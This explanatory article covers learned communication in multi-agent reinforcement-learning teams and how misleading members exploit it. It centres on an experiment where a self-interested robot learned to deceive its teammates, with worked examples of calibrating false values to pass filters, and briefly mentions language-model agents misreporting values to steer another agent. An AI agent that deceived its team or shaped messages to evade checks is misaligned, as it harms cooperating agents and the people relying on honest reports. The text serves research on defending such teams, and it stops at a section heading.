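# Robust communication in multi-agent teams with misleading or manipulative members

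## How agents learn to send messages, and how messages can mislead

Robust communication in multi-agent teams is the problem of keeping a group of cooperating machines effective when some of the messages between them are false. The machines, called agents, may be robots, drones, cars or computer programs. In many teams, the agents learn what to send and how to act on what they receive during the same training that teaches them the task, so no engineer writes the content of the messages. Such teams do well at jobs in which each member sees little of its surroundings, but because they depend on messages, they can do badly when a member breaks down, pursues a goal of its own or falls under an attacker's control. Much of the research comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of several agents that learn together by trial and error. The same problem has since appeared in teams of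 language models that write to each other in plain text.

### Why a team needs messages

*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) uses a standard test, Predator-Prey, to explain how messages help. Several robots, the predators, search a square grid for a stationary prey. Each robot sees only the cells near it. A robot that reaches the prey stays there and collects reward until the episode ends, and the reward is larger when more robots arrive. Without messages, a robot may search cells that a teammate has just searched. If the robots share what they see, each can skip cells the others have ruled out, and once one finds the prey, its neighbours can head straight there.

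Each robot in this game works under partial observation, which means that the information it receives at each step (its observation) reveals only part of the true state of the world. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and each sees only part of the state. Otherwise, an agent has either no one to message or no new information to share.

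An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has seen and received into a probability for each possible action. In all the learned systems here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each step, and the agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

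With a shared reward, every agent receives the same number at each step. With individual rewards, each agent receives its own. The difference matters a good deal for honesty. Under a shared reward a false message that hurts the team hurts its sender by exactly as much, so training gives no agent a reason to mislead. Under individual rewards it may, if two agents want the same cell or the same charging point. (Individual rewards do not make a team uncooperative by themselves. Designers can still train every agent to raise the sum of everyone's rewards.)

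When agents learn together, each agent's environment appears to keep changing because its teammates are learning too. The usual remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, normally in a simulator, the algorithm may use all observations, all actions and the true state. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations and the messages it receives. Very often the designers also train a single network and copy it into every agent. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues note that this speeds up learning in teams with a shared reward but makes the agents' behaviour less varied. It also gives every agent a full copy of the code its teammates use to write and read messages, which becomes important once an agent turns against the team.

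### From an observation to an action

Learned communication repeats four steps at every moment of the task. First, an encoder, a small neural network, turns the agent's observation into a vector (a short list of numbers), which serves as the message. Second, the agent sends this message to its neighbours, usually all agents within some radio range, and receives theirs. Third, it aggregates the vectors it has received, combining them into one by a sum, a mean or a more elaborate method. Fourth, a policy head, another small network, takes the combined vector and outputs the probabilities of the actions.

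Since each agent talks only to its neighbours, the team forms a graph, with agents as nodes and communication links as edges. A neural network in which each node updates itself from its neighbours' signals is a graph neural network, or GNN. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the exchange and the aggregation for a whole team in one line:

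$$\mathbf{X}' = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \mathbf{S}^k \, \mathbf{X} \, \mathbf{H}_k$$

$\mathbf{X}$ is a table with one row for each of the $N$ agents. Row $i$ is agent $i$'s message, a vector of $F$ numbers. $\mathbf{S}$ is an $N \times N$ table of links, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if agent $i$ can hear agent $j$, and a 0 otherwise. (*Graphs, Convolutions, and Neural Networks* (2020) calls $\mathbf{S}$ the graph shift operator, because multiplying by it shifts every signal one link along the graph.) The power $\mathbf{S}^k$ describes what arrives after $k$ hops, and $K$ is the largest number of hops the designer allows. $\mathbf{H}_k$ is a table of learned weights for information that has travelled $k$ hops. Row $i$ of the result $\mathbf{X}'$ is agent $i$'s summary of everything it heard. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function, and may repeat the operation in several layers.

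Take three robots in a line, A, B and C, where B hears both others and A and C hear only B. With $K = 2$, the formula gives robot A

$$\mathbf{x}'_A = \mathbf{x}_A \mathbf{H}_0 + \mathbf{x}_B \mathbf{H}_1 + (\mathbf{x}_A + \mathbf{x}_C)\mathbf{H}_2 .$$

The first term is A's own observation, the second is B's message, and the third is the sum B relayed of what it had heard from A and C. So A learns something about C, which is out of range, but only through B and only as part of a sum. If C is lying, or if B alters the sum, A has no separate record of C's message to examine.

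All agents use the same few weights $\mathbf{H}_k$ for all their neighbours, so a team can gain or lose members without new training. However, the formula counts every neighbour at the same distance equally, regardless of who it is or whether it should be believed.

Each part of this chain is differentiable, meaning that a small change in a message produces a small, computable change in the receiver's action probabilities. That is how a sender learns what to say. Write $\pi_i$ for the probability that receiver $i$ gives to the action it took, and $\nu$ for the parameters of the encoder. Leaving out the nonlinear function, which only adds a factor, the part of the gradient that runs through sender $j$ is

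$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_i}{\partial \mathbf{x}'_i} \cdot \left( \sum_{k=0}^{K} [\mathbf{S}^k]_{ij}\, \mathbf{H}_k^{\mathsf T} \right) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathbf{x}_j}{\partial \nu} .$$

From left to right, the factors measure how the receiver's choice depends on its digest, how the digest depends on the sender's message, and how the message depends on the sender's encoder. The middle factor is zero when no path of $K$ hops or fewer joins the two agents. Otherwise, training can multiply the expression by how well the receiver's action turned out and use the result to adjust the sender's encoder, even though the sender only sent a message.

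The gradient favours messages that make receivers act in ways that raise the reward used in training, whether or not the messages are true. With a team reward, these tend to be informative messages. When the reward belongs to one agent alone, the gradient favours messages that bring the others to serve that agent. This is how a simulated robot in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiments learned to mislead its team.

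### Where the design came from

In 2016, Foerster and colleagues compared two ways for agents to learn what messages to send. In the first, RIAL, a message is one more action, and the agent learns by trial and error which messages lead to reward. This is slow because a useful message earns no reward until the receiver interprets it correctly, and a sender that gets no reward stops sending it. The second, DIAL, connects the output of one agent's network directly to the input of another's during training. Messages are then real numbers with some noise added, and the error at the receiver passes back to the sender as in the expression above. At execution, the agent converts each number to a single bit, one if it is positive and zero otherwise, because the tasks allowed only a narrow channel.

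In the same month, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) presented CommNet in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*. CommNet kept messages continuous and gave each agent the average of the others' messages. In one test, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 each choose one of five levers, knowing only their own identity, and the group's score depends on how many different levers they pull. Agents without messages reached 0.59 of the maximum score. With messages, they reached 0.94 when trained by reward and 0.99 when trained on the correct answers.

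The traffic test by Sukhbaatar and colleagues shows more clearly how much agents can depend on messages. Up to ten cars cross a junction on a 14 by 14 grid, each seeing only the 3 by 3 block around it, and a run fails if any two cars collide within 40 steps. With the simplest network, 20.6% of runs failed without messages and 2.2% failed with them. With a network that had memory, the failure rate was 9.4% without messages and 1.6% with them. On a harder map of four connected junctions, messages reduced failures only slightly, from 26.9% to 22.5%. When the cars could not see at all, they still got through without a collision 90% of the time, which is impressive, but they had no view of their own to check the messages against.

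Averaging treats a message about a fire on the next floor like one about a spot of paint. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, replaced the average with a weighted sum. Each message has two parts, a signature $k_i$ that describes whom it concerns and a value $v_i$ with the content. The receiver $j$ forms a query $q_j$ from its own situation, and the weight of sender $i$ is

$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_j \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji} v_i ,$$

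where $d$ is the length of the signature and $c_j$ the combined message. In one of their tests, a robot looking for blue began to attend to a teammate as that teammate passed over a blue square. It would be easy to take these weights for a kind of trust, but they measure relevance. And the sender writes the signature. An agent that knew roughly what a receiver was looking for could send a large matching signature, take nearly all the weight and drown out the honest senders.

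Robotics researchers took up graph neural networks (GNNs) at about this time. In *Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks*, Tolstaya, Paulos and colleagues (2019) studied flocking, in which robots must match speed without colliding, with a baseline swarm of 100. They trained a local controller to imitate a central one that knew every position and velocity. The local controller used information relayed over several hops, and it came closer to the central controller than a rule based only on immediate neighbours. *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2019) applied the idea to robots finding their way among obstacles. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Agent Perimeter Defense* (2023), that planner used only local observation and messages from neighbours, yet performed nearly as well as an expert. *GAMBIT*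 (October 2026), a planner for teams of moving robots, still follows this design, with an encoder, GNN layers that pass messages within a fixed radius, and a decoder that picks the motion.

### Channels that lose or delay messages

Nearly all of this training happens in simulators where every message arrives on time and unchanged. In April 2026, Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues reviewed how far the field had moved from that assumption. Some of the methods they review route all messages through a central node, which builds a picture of the whole team and so needs a perfect link to every agent. In the others, agents communicate only with nearby neighbours. Of the eleven methods whose tests they tabulate, two were tested with noisy messages, one with lost messages and one with limited bandwidth. Team sizes ranged from two to 60 agents. Their list of constraints does not include deliberately false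 messages.

Work on real robots has gone further with imperfect channels. *A Framework for Real-World Multi-Robot Systems Running Decentralized GNN-Based Policies* (2021) ran decentralised policies based on graph neural networks on five small ground robots over an ad hoc wireless network, whereas earlier tests had used centralised simulation. *A Scalable Multi-Robot Framework for Decentralized and Asynchronous Perception-Action-Communication Loops* (2023) flew 20 quadrotors that did not have to synchronise their messages. In *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning* (2026), total delays under 0.2 seconds lengthened the quadrotors' tasks by 3.8% and 5.5% on average, and the harm became serious only as the delay approached the half-second interval between planning updates. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative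 Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) cut off all messages for part of each run, up to 95% of the time steps in the most severe trials. The robots fell back on the plans they had already made, and success declined gradually.

These results are not evidence about deception. A robot whose radio goes silent can tell that it has received nothing and turn to an older plan, but a false message arrives on time and in the right format, so the robot adds it to the sum like any other.

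### One false number

The way an agent aggregates messages can greatly affect how far one false message misleads it. Suppose a robot asks three neighbours how crowded the corridor ahead is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and they report 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 0.25. If the second neighbour sends 9 instead, the mean rises to $(0.20 + 9 + 0.30)/3 \approx 3.17$, about ten times the highest honest report, while the median rises only to 0.30.

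The second neighbour can do something worse than make the mean jump, because it can set the mean to any value $m$ by sending $3m - 0.50$. If it wants the robot to believe 0.40, it sends 0.70, which is an ordinary reading. More honest neighbours dilute the effect, but the liar can make up for that by sending a larger number, since nothing bounds its share of a mean or a sum, including the sum with learned weights in the GNN formula above.

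With the median, the result stays between the two honest values, 0.20 and 0.30, whatever the second neighbour sends. That protection depends on an honest majority. If the first neighbour also sends 9, the reports are 9, 9 and 0.30, and the median is 9. The median can also fail when every neighbour is honest. If only one neighbour can see the crowd and truthfully reports 0.90, the median discards the most useful report. Robots communicate because they see different things, so an unusual message may be false, or it may contain information the other robots lack. A team that always takes the median can therefore lose clean performance, which is its performance when every message is honest.

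### Who sends false messages, and what they know

Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, define a cooperative agent as one that uses the shared encoder, aggregation and policy, all trained for the team's objective. A non-cooperative agent departs from these, and the paper focuses on departures in the encoder. The agent may be broken, with a dead camera or a corrupted memory, in which case its messages serve no goal. It may also be self-interested, maximising its own reward and ignoring everyone else's. Any harm to the others is then a by-product, but that doesn't make the harm smaller.

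The false message can also come from outside the team. An outsider that gets onto the network can change a message in transit while the robot that sent it behaves normally. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) studies an attacker that alters only the messages reaching one victim. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) explains why an attacker might prefer changing messages to tampering with a robot's actions: a robot made to act badly earns a poor reward, which somebody may notice. The same paper distinguishes such attacks from the usual ones on neural networks, in which the attacker changes every input by a tiny amount. Here the attacker may change only a few messages, but by any amount, as with the 9 above, and the victim does not know which ones were changed. A defence that looks only at the messages received may be unable to tell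 a lying sender from a corrupted link. A defence that authenticates senders with digital signatures can detect tampering in transit, but not a lie signed by a legitimate member.

Methods for robust consensus, in which agents must agree on a common value, can guarantee success with up to a fixed number of bad members, provided the network has enough redundant links. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a team with learned messages may have no common value to agree on, so these guarantees do not carry over directly. The hardest case is a Byzantine agent, which may behave in any way and may tell different lies to different receivers. The GNN formula has only one row per sender, so it does not represent an agent that sends different messages to different receivers.

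Mitchell and colleagues make two further assumptions that many defences share. The bad members are anonymous, so the team can identify them only by their messages. They are also unknown, meaning the team cannot train against their behaviour beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues sort bad members into four classes by what they know about the team, which can vary a great deal. The corridor example can show the difference. Suppose the receiver drops suspicious reports before taking the mean, using either a range check that drops anything outside 0 to 1 or a comparison that drops anything more than 0.20 from the median. The honest neighbours still report 0.20 and 0.30.

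| Class | What the sender knows | What it might send | Mean after range check | Mean after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Nothing it uses; its messages serve no goal | 9, from a broken sensor | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Naive | The team's encoder and policy, and how aggregation treats normal messages, but not that any check exists | 9, to push the mean up | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cautious | The same, and that there may be a check of some kind | 1.00, the top of the normal range | 0.50 | 0.25 |
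| Omniscient | Everything, including the exact check | The highest value that will pass: 1.00 or 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The range check stops the naive sender but not the cautious one, which stays within normal values without knowing why it needs to. The comparison stops both. The omniscient sender gets past the comparison by sending exactly 0.50, but it can now get only a much smaller lie through. Good defences often limit what a fully informed attacker can do without stopping it entirely.

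How seriously to take omniscient senders is a matter of judgement. Mitchell and colleagues want a defence that works as well as possible against senders with low to medium knowledge, as long as it does not leave the team much more exposed to omniscient ones. That seems reasonable for robots that mostly fail by breaking. It seems less reasonable when every agent runs a copy of the same network, because a member that turns against its team already has the team's encoder and policy in memory, along with the check if that is part of the network.

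## A self-interested robot learns to mislead its team

In 2020, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a team of simulated robots to cooperate through learned messages, then introduced a robot that learned to maximise only its own reward. In a floor-covering task, this robot collected more than twice as much reward as its average teammate, largely by sending the others false messages. Its reward included no term for lying or doing harm. Researchers have since reused the task to test defences.

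### One channel, two objectives

Researchers studying self-interested agents had usually given each agent a separate learning system that treats the other agents as part of the environment. Gradients do not pass between these systems, so a sender cannot learn from its receivers' choices as it does in a GNN. But the GNN uses the same weights for every robot, so if one robot adjusted them for its own benefit, it would also change them for all its teammates.

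Blumenkamp and Prorok kept the single network and let each agent have its own weights inside it. The learned weights $\mathbf{H}_k$ in the GNN formula are known as filter taps. In the new version, which they call heterogeneous, agent $i$ has taps of its own:

$$\mathbf{x}'_i = \sum_{k=0}^{K} [\mathbf{S}^k]_i \, \mathbf{X} \, \mathbf{H}_k^{(i)}$$

Here $[\mathbf{S}^k]_i$ is row $i$ of the table of links after $k$ hops. Agents may still share taps, and all the cooperative ones do. The self-interested agent, agent $n$, has its own taps, encoder and policy head. $\theta^c$ denotes all the parameters that the cooperative agents share, and $\theta^n$ denotes those of agent $n$. Training can now change $\theta^n$ while keeping $\theta^c$ fixed, and gradients still pass back through the teammates' networks to agent $n$'s encoder.

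The taps act on the messages an agent receives. Its encoder produces the messages it first sends, so false messages originate in the encoder. (When the network repeats the exchange in several layers, the taps of one layer also affect what the agent sends in the next.) A robot can therefore read its neighbours' messages correctly while sending false ones, and the network processes true and false messages in the same way.

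### Credit for moving the others

An ordinary policy gradient for agent $i$, without communication, is

$$g^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta} \log \pi^i(a^i \mid z^i)\, A^i(s)\right],$$

where $z^i$ is the agent's observation and $a^i$ its action. The advantage $A^i(s)$ measures how much better things turned out for agent $i$ than it could expect in state $s$. If the advantage is positive, the update makes the action more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

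Once agents communicate, each agent's action also depends on the parameters of everyone whose messages reach it. For the cooperative team, Blumenkamp and Prorok therefore pair every agent's action with every agent's advantage. Added up over the team, the gradient is

$$g^{c} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta^c} \log \pi^j(a^j \mid z)\, A^i(s)\Big],$$

with $z$ now standing for all the observations together. An action that costs one robot a little and gains another a lot receives positive credit overall, so training climbs towards a high sum of returns. The self-interested agent uses

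$$g^{n} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j(a^j \mid z)\, A^n(s)\Big].$$

Only agent $n$'s advantage remains, and only its parameters change, but the sum still runs over every teammate $j$. Since the teammate's parameters are fixed, the factor $\nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j$ can be nonzero only because $j$ receives information from $n$, directly or through others. This factor measures how a change in $n$'s messages would alter the probability of $j$'s action. If that action turned out well for $n$, the update changes $n$'s messages to make $j$ take it more often.

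Suppose a teammate stands at a fork. The room on the left holds ten uncovered cells, each worth one point, and the corridor on the right holds none. If the teammate takes the room, it gets the ten points, and if it takes the corridor, the self-interested robot gets them. At present the teammate goes each way half the time. Either robot can then expect five points, and the self-interested robot's advantage is $+5$ when the teammate takes the corridor and $-5$ when it takes the room. Let $s$ be the rate at which one number in the message raises the log-odds of the corridor. With an even choice, the derivative of the log-probability is $s/2$ for the corridor and $-s/2$ for the room, so the average update to that number is

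$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{s}{2} \cdot 5 \;+\; \tfrac12 \cdot \left(-\tfrac{s}{2}\right) \cdot (-5) \;=\; 2.5\,s .$$

Training moves the number in whichever direction sends the teammate down the empty corridor. Under the cooperative gradient, the update would be zero because the teammate's loss would cancel the robot's gain. The update would also be zero if the self-interested robot's reward did not depend on where the teammate went, because the robot's advantage would be the same whichever way the teammate went and the two halves of the update would cancel.

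Blumenkamp and Prorok prove that following either gradient converges to a local maximum of the team's summed return in the cooperative case, and of agent $n$'s own return in the self-interested case. The proof assumes a differentiable policy, slow enough updates and a compatible critic (the network that estimates advantages). They trained their robots with a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can change a policy, so the proof supports the approach but does not strictly cover those robots.

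### In what sense the manipulation emerged

The stated goal of the work was to show that self-interested agents can learn adversarial communication "without explicitly optimizing for it". That phrase describes the reward accurately, since the robot earned points for its own cells or its own goal and nothing for a teammate's failure. In contrast, the designers of an attacker like those studied in *Finding the Weakest Link* can tell it to push the victim towards the action that the victim rates worst.

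The claim is weaker as a description of the training algorithm. The teammates' terms in $g^n$ serve only to credit messages for influencing other agents in ways that benefit agent $n$. Without those terms, a robot could be just as selfish, but it would learn from the outcomes of its own actions, and its encoder would learn only what helped its own choices.

The teammates' terms are part of the exact derivative of agent $n$'s expected return, because its messages affect what the others do. They were not added as an incentive to lie, and leaving them out would make the estimate of that derivative worse. It seems fairest to say that the training directly optimises influence over the others, and that deception follows when false messages raise agent $n$'s return more than true ones would. Any harm to the team is always a side effect.

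The experiment has no run without those terms, so it doesn't show how much they matter in practice. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a different game, in which a self-interested agent belongs to a population that makes donations. A donor gives up some reward to benefit a recipient, who then publishes a rating of the donor between 0 and 1 that affects how others treat the donor later. Ratings bring the rater no direct reward, so they benefit the rater only by changing what others do. An agent that differentiated its reward through the other agents' policies learned to vary both its donations and its ratings with the situation, and it reached 99% of the reward under full cooperation. Standard methods that learned from sampled rewards settled on the same output whatever the situation. A donation game is very different from a warehouse task,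 but the result suggests that a selfish learner without a gradient through its teammates might have found useful lies much harder to discover.

### Three tasks and three phases

Blumenkamp and Prorok used grid worlds in which each robot moves one cell at a time or waits. A robot sees nearby obstacles and, depending on the task, either the cells it has covered or its goal. It learns where the other robots are and where they have been only by communicating with robots within a fixed range.

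In the coverage task, six robots sweep a 24 by 24 grid with obstacles on 40% of its cells, which leaves about 346 free. A robot earns one point for each cell it is the first to cover. Test runs last 346 steps, the fewest a single robot would need to visit every free cell. In split coverage, also with six robots, a wall with a single gap divides the grid. The robots start on the left but earn points only on the right, and test runs last 288 steps.

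The path-planning task puts 16 robots in a 12 by 12 grid laid out like a warehouse. Each has its own goal and earns one point for every step it spends there, up to 50. Two robots cannot occupy the same cell, so a robot may have to wait for another to pass, or may find one blocking the only free aisle.

The experiment had three phases. The cooperative robots first trained together. The self-interested robot then trained while the team's policy stayed frozen, and finally the cooperative robots trained again in its presence. The self-interested robot trained for many more steps than the team it faced: 40 million versus 20 million in coverage, 15 million versus 2 million in split coverage, and 35 million versus 16 million in path planning.

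The table gives the average return per robot over 100 test episodes, with the standard deviation.

| Condition | Coverage, cooperative | Coverage, self-interested | Split coverage, cooperative | Split coverage, self-interested | Path planning, cooperative | Path planning, self-interested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team alone | 67.1 ± 2.8 | – | 52.9 ± 0.5 | – | 29.1 ± 6.0 | – |
| Team alone, no messages | 63.2 ± 5.9 | – | 38.9 ± 11.0 | – | 22.4 ± 6.6 | – |
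| Self-interested robot silent | 58.6 ± 2.3 | 45.5 ± 10.0 | 47.5 ± 1.9 | 27.6 ± 9.4 | 28.0 ± 6.6 | 17.8 ± 19.8 |
| Self-interested robot sends | 45.6 ± 5.2 | 103.7 ± 21.1 | 34.8 ± 3.0 | 90.9 ± 15.0 | 8.9 ± 4.3 | 37.7 ± 10.1 |
| After re-adaptation | 60.8 ± 2.7 | 32.9 ± 13.3 | 50.8 ± 1.4 | 10.4 ± 6.8 | 27.1 ± 5.0 | 5.6 ± 13.8 |

### What the lies gained and what they cost

In coverage, the cooperative robots' scores fell from 67.1 points each to 45.6, while the self-interested robot collected 103.7. When it could not send messages, it collected 45.5. Sending messages raised its return by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. Without the ability to send them, it did worse than its average teammate in all three tasks.

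These percentages may overstate how much lying helps the robot. Blumenkamp and Prorok describe the silent case as a variant in which the robot cannot send messages to the others, and they do not say whether they trained it separately. If they took a robot that had learned to rely on lying and blocked its messages, a selfish robot trained from the start without sending messages might have done better than 45.5.

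The self-interested robot's messages account for only part of the fall from 67.1 to 45.6. The paper describes this robot as replacing a member of the team, but six robots averaging 67.1 would have covered about 403 cells, and the map has only about 346. Five robots would have covered about 336, so the original team almost certainly had five members when tested, with the self-interested robot added as a sixth. Another robot competing for the same cells lowers everyone's average even if it sends nothing. The average was 58.6 with the robot present but silent, and 45.6 when the robot also sent messages. By this count, the messages account for about 60% of the cooperative robots' loss in coverage, 70% in split coverage and 95% in path planning.

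A later rerun supports the view that the self-interested robot's messages caused most of the team's loss in performance. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, trained new policies for the coverage task with the original code and tested three cooperative robots alongside one self-interested one. When the self-interested robot behaved as before but sent correct messages, the team did about as well as when that robot sent nothing, so its presence alone explained little of the loss.

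The kind of damage differed a good deal between the tasks. Adding up the table, the six robots in coverage collected about 332 points when one of them lied and about 339 when it was silent. In split coverage the total was about 265 either way. The robots still covered nearly all the floor, and the liar mainly took points that would have gone to others. Someone who cared only about a clean floor at the end of the run would have noticed very little. (The runs are long enough for one robot to finish the job alone, so the totals would not show whether the lies slowed the team down.)

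The damage was much greater in path planning. With 15 cooperative robots and one self-interested robot, the whole group collected about 438 points when the self-interested robot was silent and 171 when it sent messages. Its own return rose by about 20 points, while its teammates together lost about 287, or 14 for every point it gained. The teammates averaged 8.9 points each, far below the 22.4 averaged by a cooperative team that never communicated. Points in this task do not come from a fixed pool, and a robot that waits or takes a detour because of a false message earns nothing for anybody.

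### Reading the messages

A learned message is a list of numbers with no obvious meaning, so a drop in the team's score does not show that a robot lied. To check, Blumenkamp and Prorok built an interpreter. They recorded 50,000 training examples, each pairing a cooperative robot's observation with the message its encoder produced, and trained a second network to reconstruct the map from the message. Given any message, the interpreter draws the local map that a cooperative robot would most likely have seen when sending it. In path planning, the drawing shows the robot's goal instead of the cells it has covered.

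They then compared the drawings with the true maps using mean average precision, where 1 is a perfect match. The main examples for cooperative robots scored 0.82 in coverage, 0.66 in split coverage and 1.00 in path planning. Those for the self-interested robot scored 0.29, 0.11 and 0.32 on the same tasks. Its messages, read in the team's own code, misrepresented where it had been or where it was going.

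A low score alone would leave some doubt, because the interpreter learned only from cooperative messages. It could produce nonsense when given an unfamiliar message, and the receivers might treat that message differently. To test how the messages affected the receivers, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another interpreter to reconstruct each robot's estimate of what the whole team had covered, using the combined vector the robot holds after the exchange. In two sets of examples, the cooperative robots' estimates scored 0.84 and 0.93 while the self-interested robot was silent, and 0.38 and 0.42 once it was sending.

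The false messages therefore reached the receivers and distorted their picture of the floor. This does not show whether the messages looked like ordinary ones. If they did, they would be much harder to filter out.

### A floor with nothing to compete for

The fork example suggests that the pressure to mislead should vanish when the others' choices cannot affect the self-interested robot's reward. Blumenkamp and Prorok tested this by dividing a grid in half with a solid wall. The self-interested robot was alone on the left, and the cooperative robots were on the right. All the robots could still exchange messages across the wall, and the self-interested robot trained with the same gradient as before.

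The self-interested robot learned to cover its own half, and the cooperative robots covered theirs as well as before. Turning its messages on or off made no difference to either side. When the experimenters instead placed it in the right half with the others, its reward again rose as theirs fell. In this environment, selfishness and an open channel therefore did not produce manipulation unless the robots were also competing for the same cells.

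The robot behind the wall didn't necessarily learn to tell the truth. Its training neither rewarded nor penalized the effect of its messages, so they may have been useless or even false without doing any harm. This robot is also an extreme case, because most real teams share something, if only a doorway or a charging point. In path planning, robots with different goals can do a lot of damage merely by getting in each other's way.

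Language-model agents competing for cells have shown a similar pattern. In a game from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent knows the true values of a set of grid cells and reports values to a second agent, which chooses first. The informed agent often misreported, most often by calling a 2 a 1 or a 1 a 2, and so steered the other towards the worse cells. The small shifts kept its reports believable. The agent reported plain values rather than learned vectors, so the game is relevant to the incentive to mislead but reveals little about how a robot's encoder learns to do it.

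### Letting the team learn again

In the third phase, the cooperative robots continued training with the self-interested robot among them. Blumenkamp and Prorok report that the team recovered to a level on par with the purely cooperative case. Taken at face value, the averages are slightly lower than that. The team returned to 60.8 points per robot in coverage, about 9% below the original 67.1, and finished 4% below its original score in split coverage and 7% below in path planning. The gap in coverage is more than twice the standard deviation between episodes, which is too large to attribute to chance over 100 episodes.

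However, 67.1 is probably the wrong comparison, since it seems to come from five robots and there are now six. An equal share of the 346 cells would be 57.7 per robot. The re-adapted team averaged 60.8, slightly more than that, so by this standard it had fully recovered in coverage. The self-interested robot was down to 32.9, less than it had collected when it was silent. In path planning, where the robots don't divide a fixed pool, the team still fell slightly short, and the gap is even smaller when compared with the 28.0 it averaged alongside a silent self-interested robot.

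It is less clear what the team learned. It may have learned to ignore the false messages or to treat them as lies. It may also have changed the code its members use to communicate. Piazza and Behzadan found signs of such a change when they repeated the re-adaptation. A message filter that had worked well on the original team became ineffective afterwards, and they concluded that the new messages most likely fell outside the range the filter had learned to accept. They expect the same problem with the more elaborate filter that Mitchell and colleagues tested on this coverage task. If the code did change, the self-interested robot would also have had more trouble interpreting its teammates' messages, which might partly explain why it ended up worse off than when it was silent.

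A team that retrains may therefore have to retrain its filter too. Retraining also requires a reward signal and many more training steps with the misleading robot, which are much easier to arrange in a simulator than in a working warehouse.

Another weakness of the recovery is that the team adapted to a liar that did not adapt in return. The self-interested policy stayed fixed in the rerun by Piazza and Behzadan, and Blumenkamp and Prorok leave joint training of both sides to future work. A related result on free-riding suggests that this matters. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained cooperative agents against different kinds of exploiter, then tested them with a newly trained defector, using a score on which values near 1 mean that defectors gain little by defecting. Agents trained against a static exploiter scored 1.8 to 2.2. Those trained against a learning exploiter scored about 1.2 to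 1.5, with little difference between facing one and facing a whole population. The defectors in that study took more than their share and did not send false messages, but a team that has met only one liar could easily have the same weakness.

### How far the result reaches

The original experiment had several limits, some more important than others. It used small grids, robots that move one cell at a time, one manipulator, and a team whose policies were frozen. The training process could also differentiate through those policies.

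The need for access to the other agents' policies is probably the least reassuring of these requirements. A robot that shares its team's network already has a copy of those policies, and Lin and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes manage without one. Their agent watched how the others had acted and rated in past encounters, fitted small networks to predict them, froze those networks and differentiated its own reward through them. It reached 99% of the full-cooperation payoff, the same as with direct access. When each pair of agents met only once, the payoff dropped to 79% and the agent gave everyone the same rating, because the effect of a rating on its own future reward was too weak to learn from.

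That work is the closest extension of the 2020 mechanism, but it does not replicate the robot result. Its ratings are single numbers rather than learned vectors, and the other agents followed fixed rules. Some of the agent's learned behavior was closer to flattery than to lying, because the agent gained by raising the reputation of partners who gave more when others thought well of them.

Other work from 2026 studies learned or internal messages in teams that already have bad members. Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, looks for faulty or hostile agents in simulated teams of traffic signals with learned communication, under attacks such as flipped observations and fixed actions. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) places malicious specialists among language models that pass each other internal state instead of text. Both papers examine what a team can do about such members, whereas the 2020 experiment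 examined how a member comes to mislead.

The effect of several manipulators is hard to predict from a test with one. Two self-interested robots might mislead the team together, or spend much of their effort misleading each other. In *Learning to Contest*, a lone free-rider did best, and groups of two or more gained almost nothing because fewer cooperative agents were left to exploit. That result may not carry over to messages, since a few liars who back up each other's story could be more convincing than one.

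The experiment's most serious limitation is that the rest of the team was frozen. The self-interested robot trained for tens of millions of steps with receivers that never changed how they interpreted its messages, however often it misled them. Receivers that can learn have a reason to stop trusting such a sender, and once they do, it no longer gains by misleading them. If both sides keep adapting, the outcome depends on how far their interests overlap.

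## When a sender and a receiver want different things

Economists studied what happens when both sides adapt long before researchers trained robots to communicate. In their simplest model, a sender knows something the receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that matters to both. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the two prefer different actions and understand each other's incentives, the messages become vaguer as their interests diverge and eventually carry no information.

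This kind of communication is called cheap talk. According to the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), the sender gives up nothing by sending a message and is not committed to any later action, and the receiver cannot verify the message. The messages between the robots in the coverage task fit this description well.

### How much a biased sender can say

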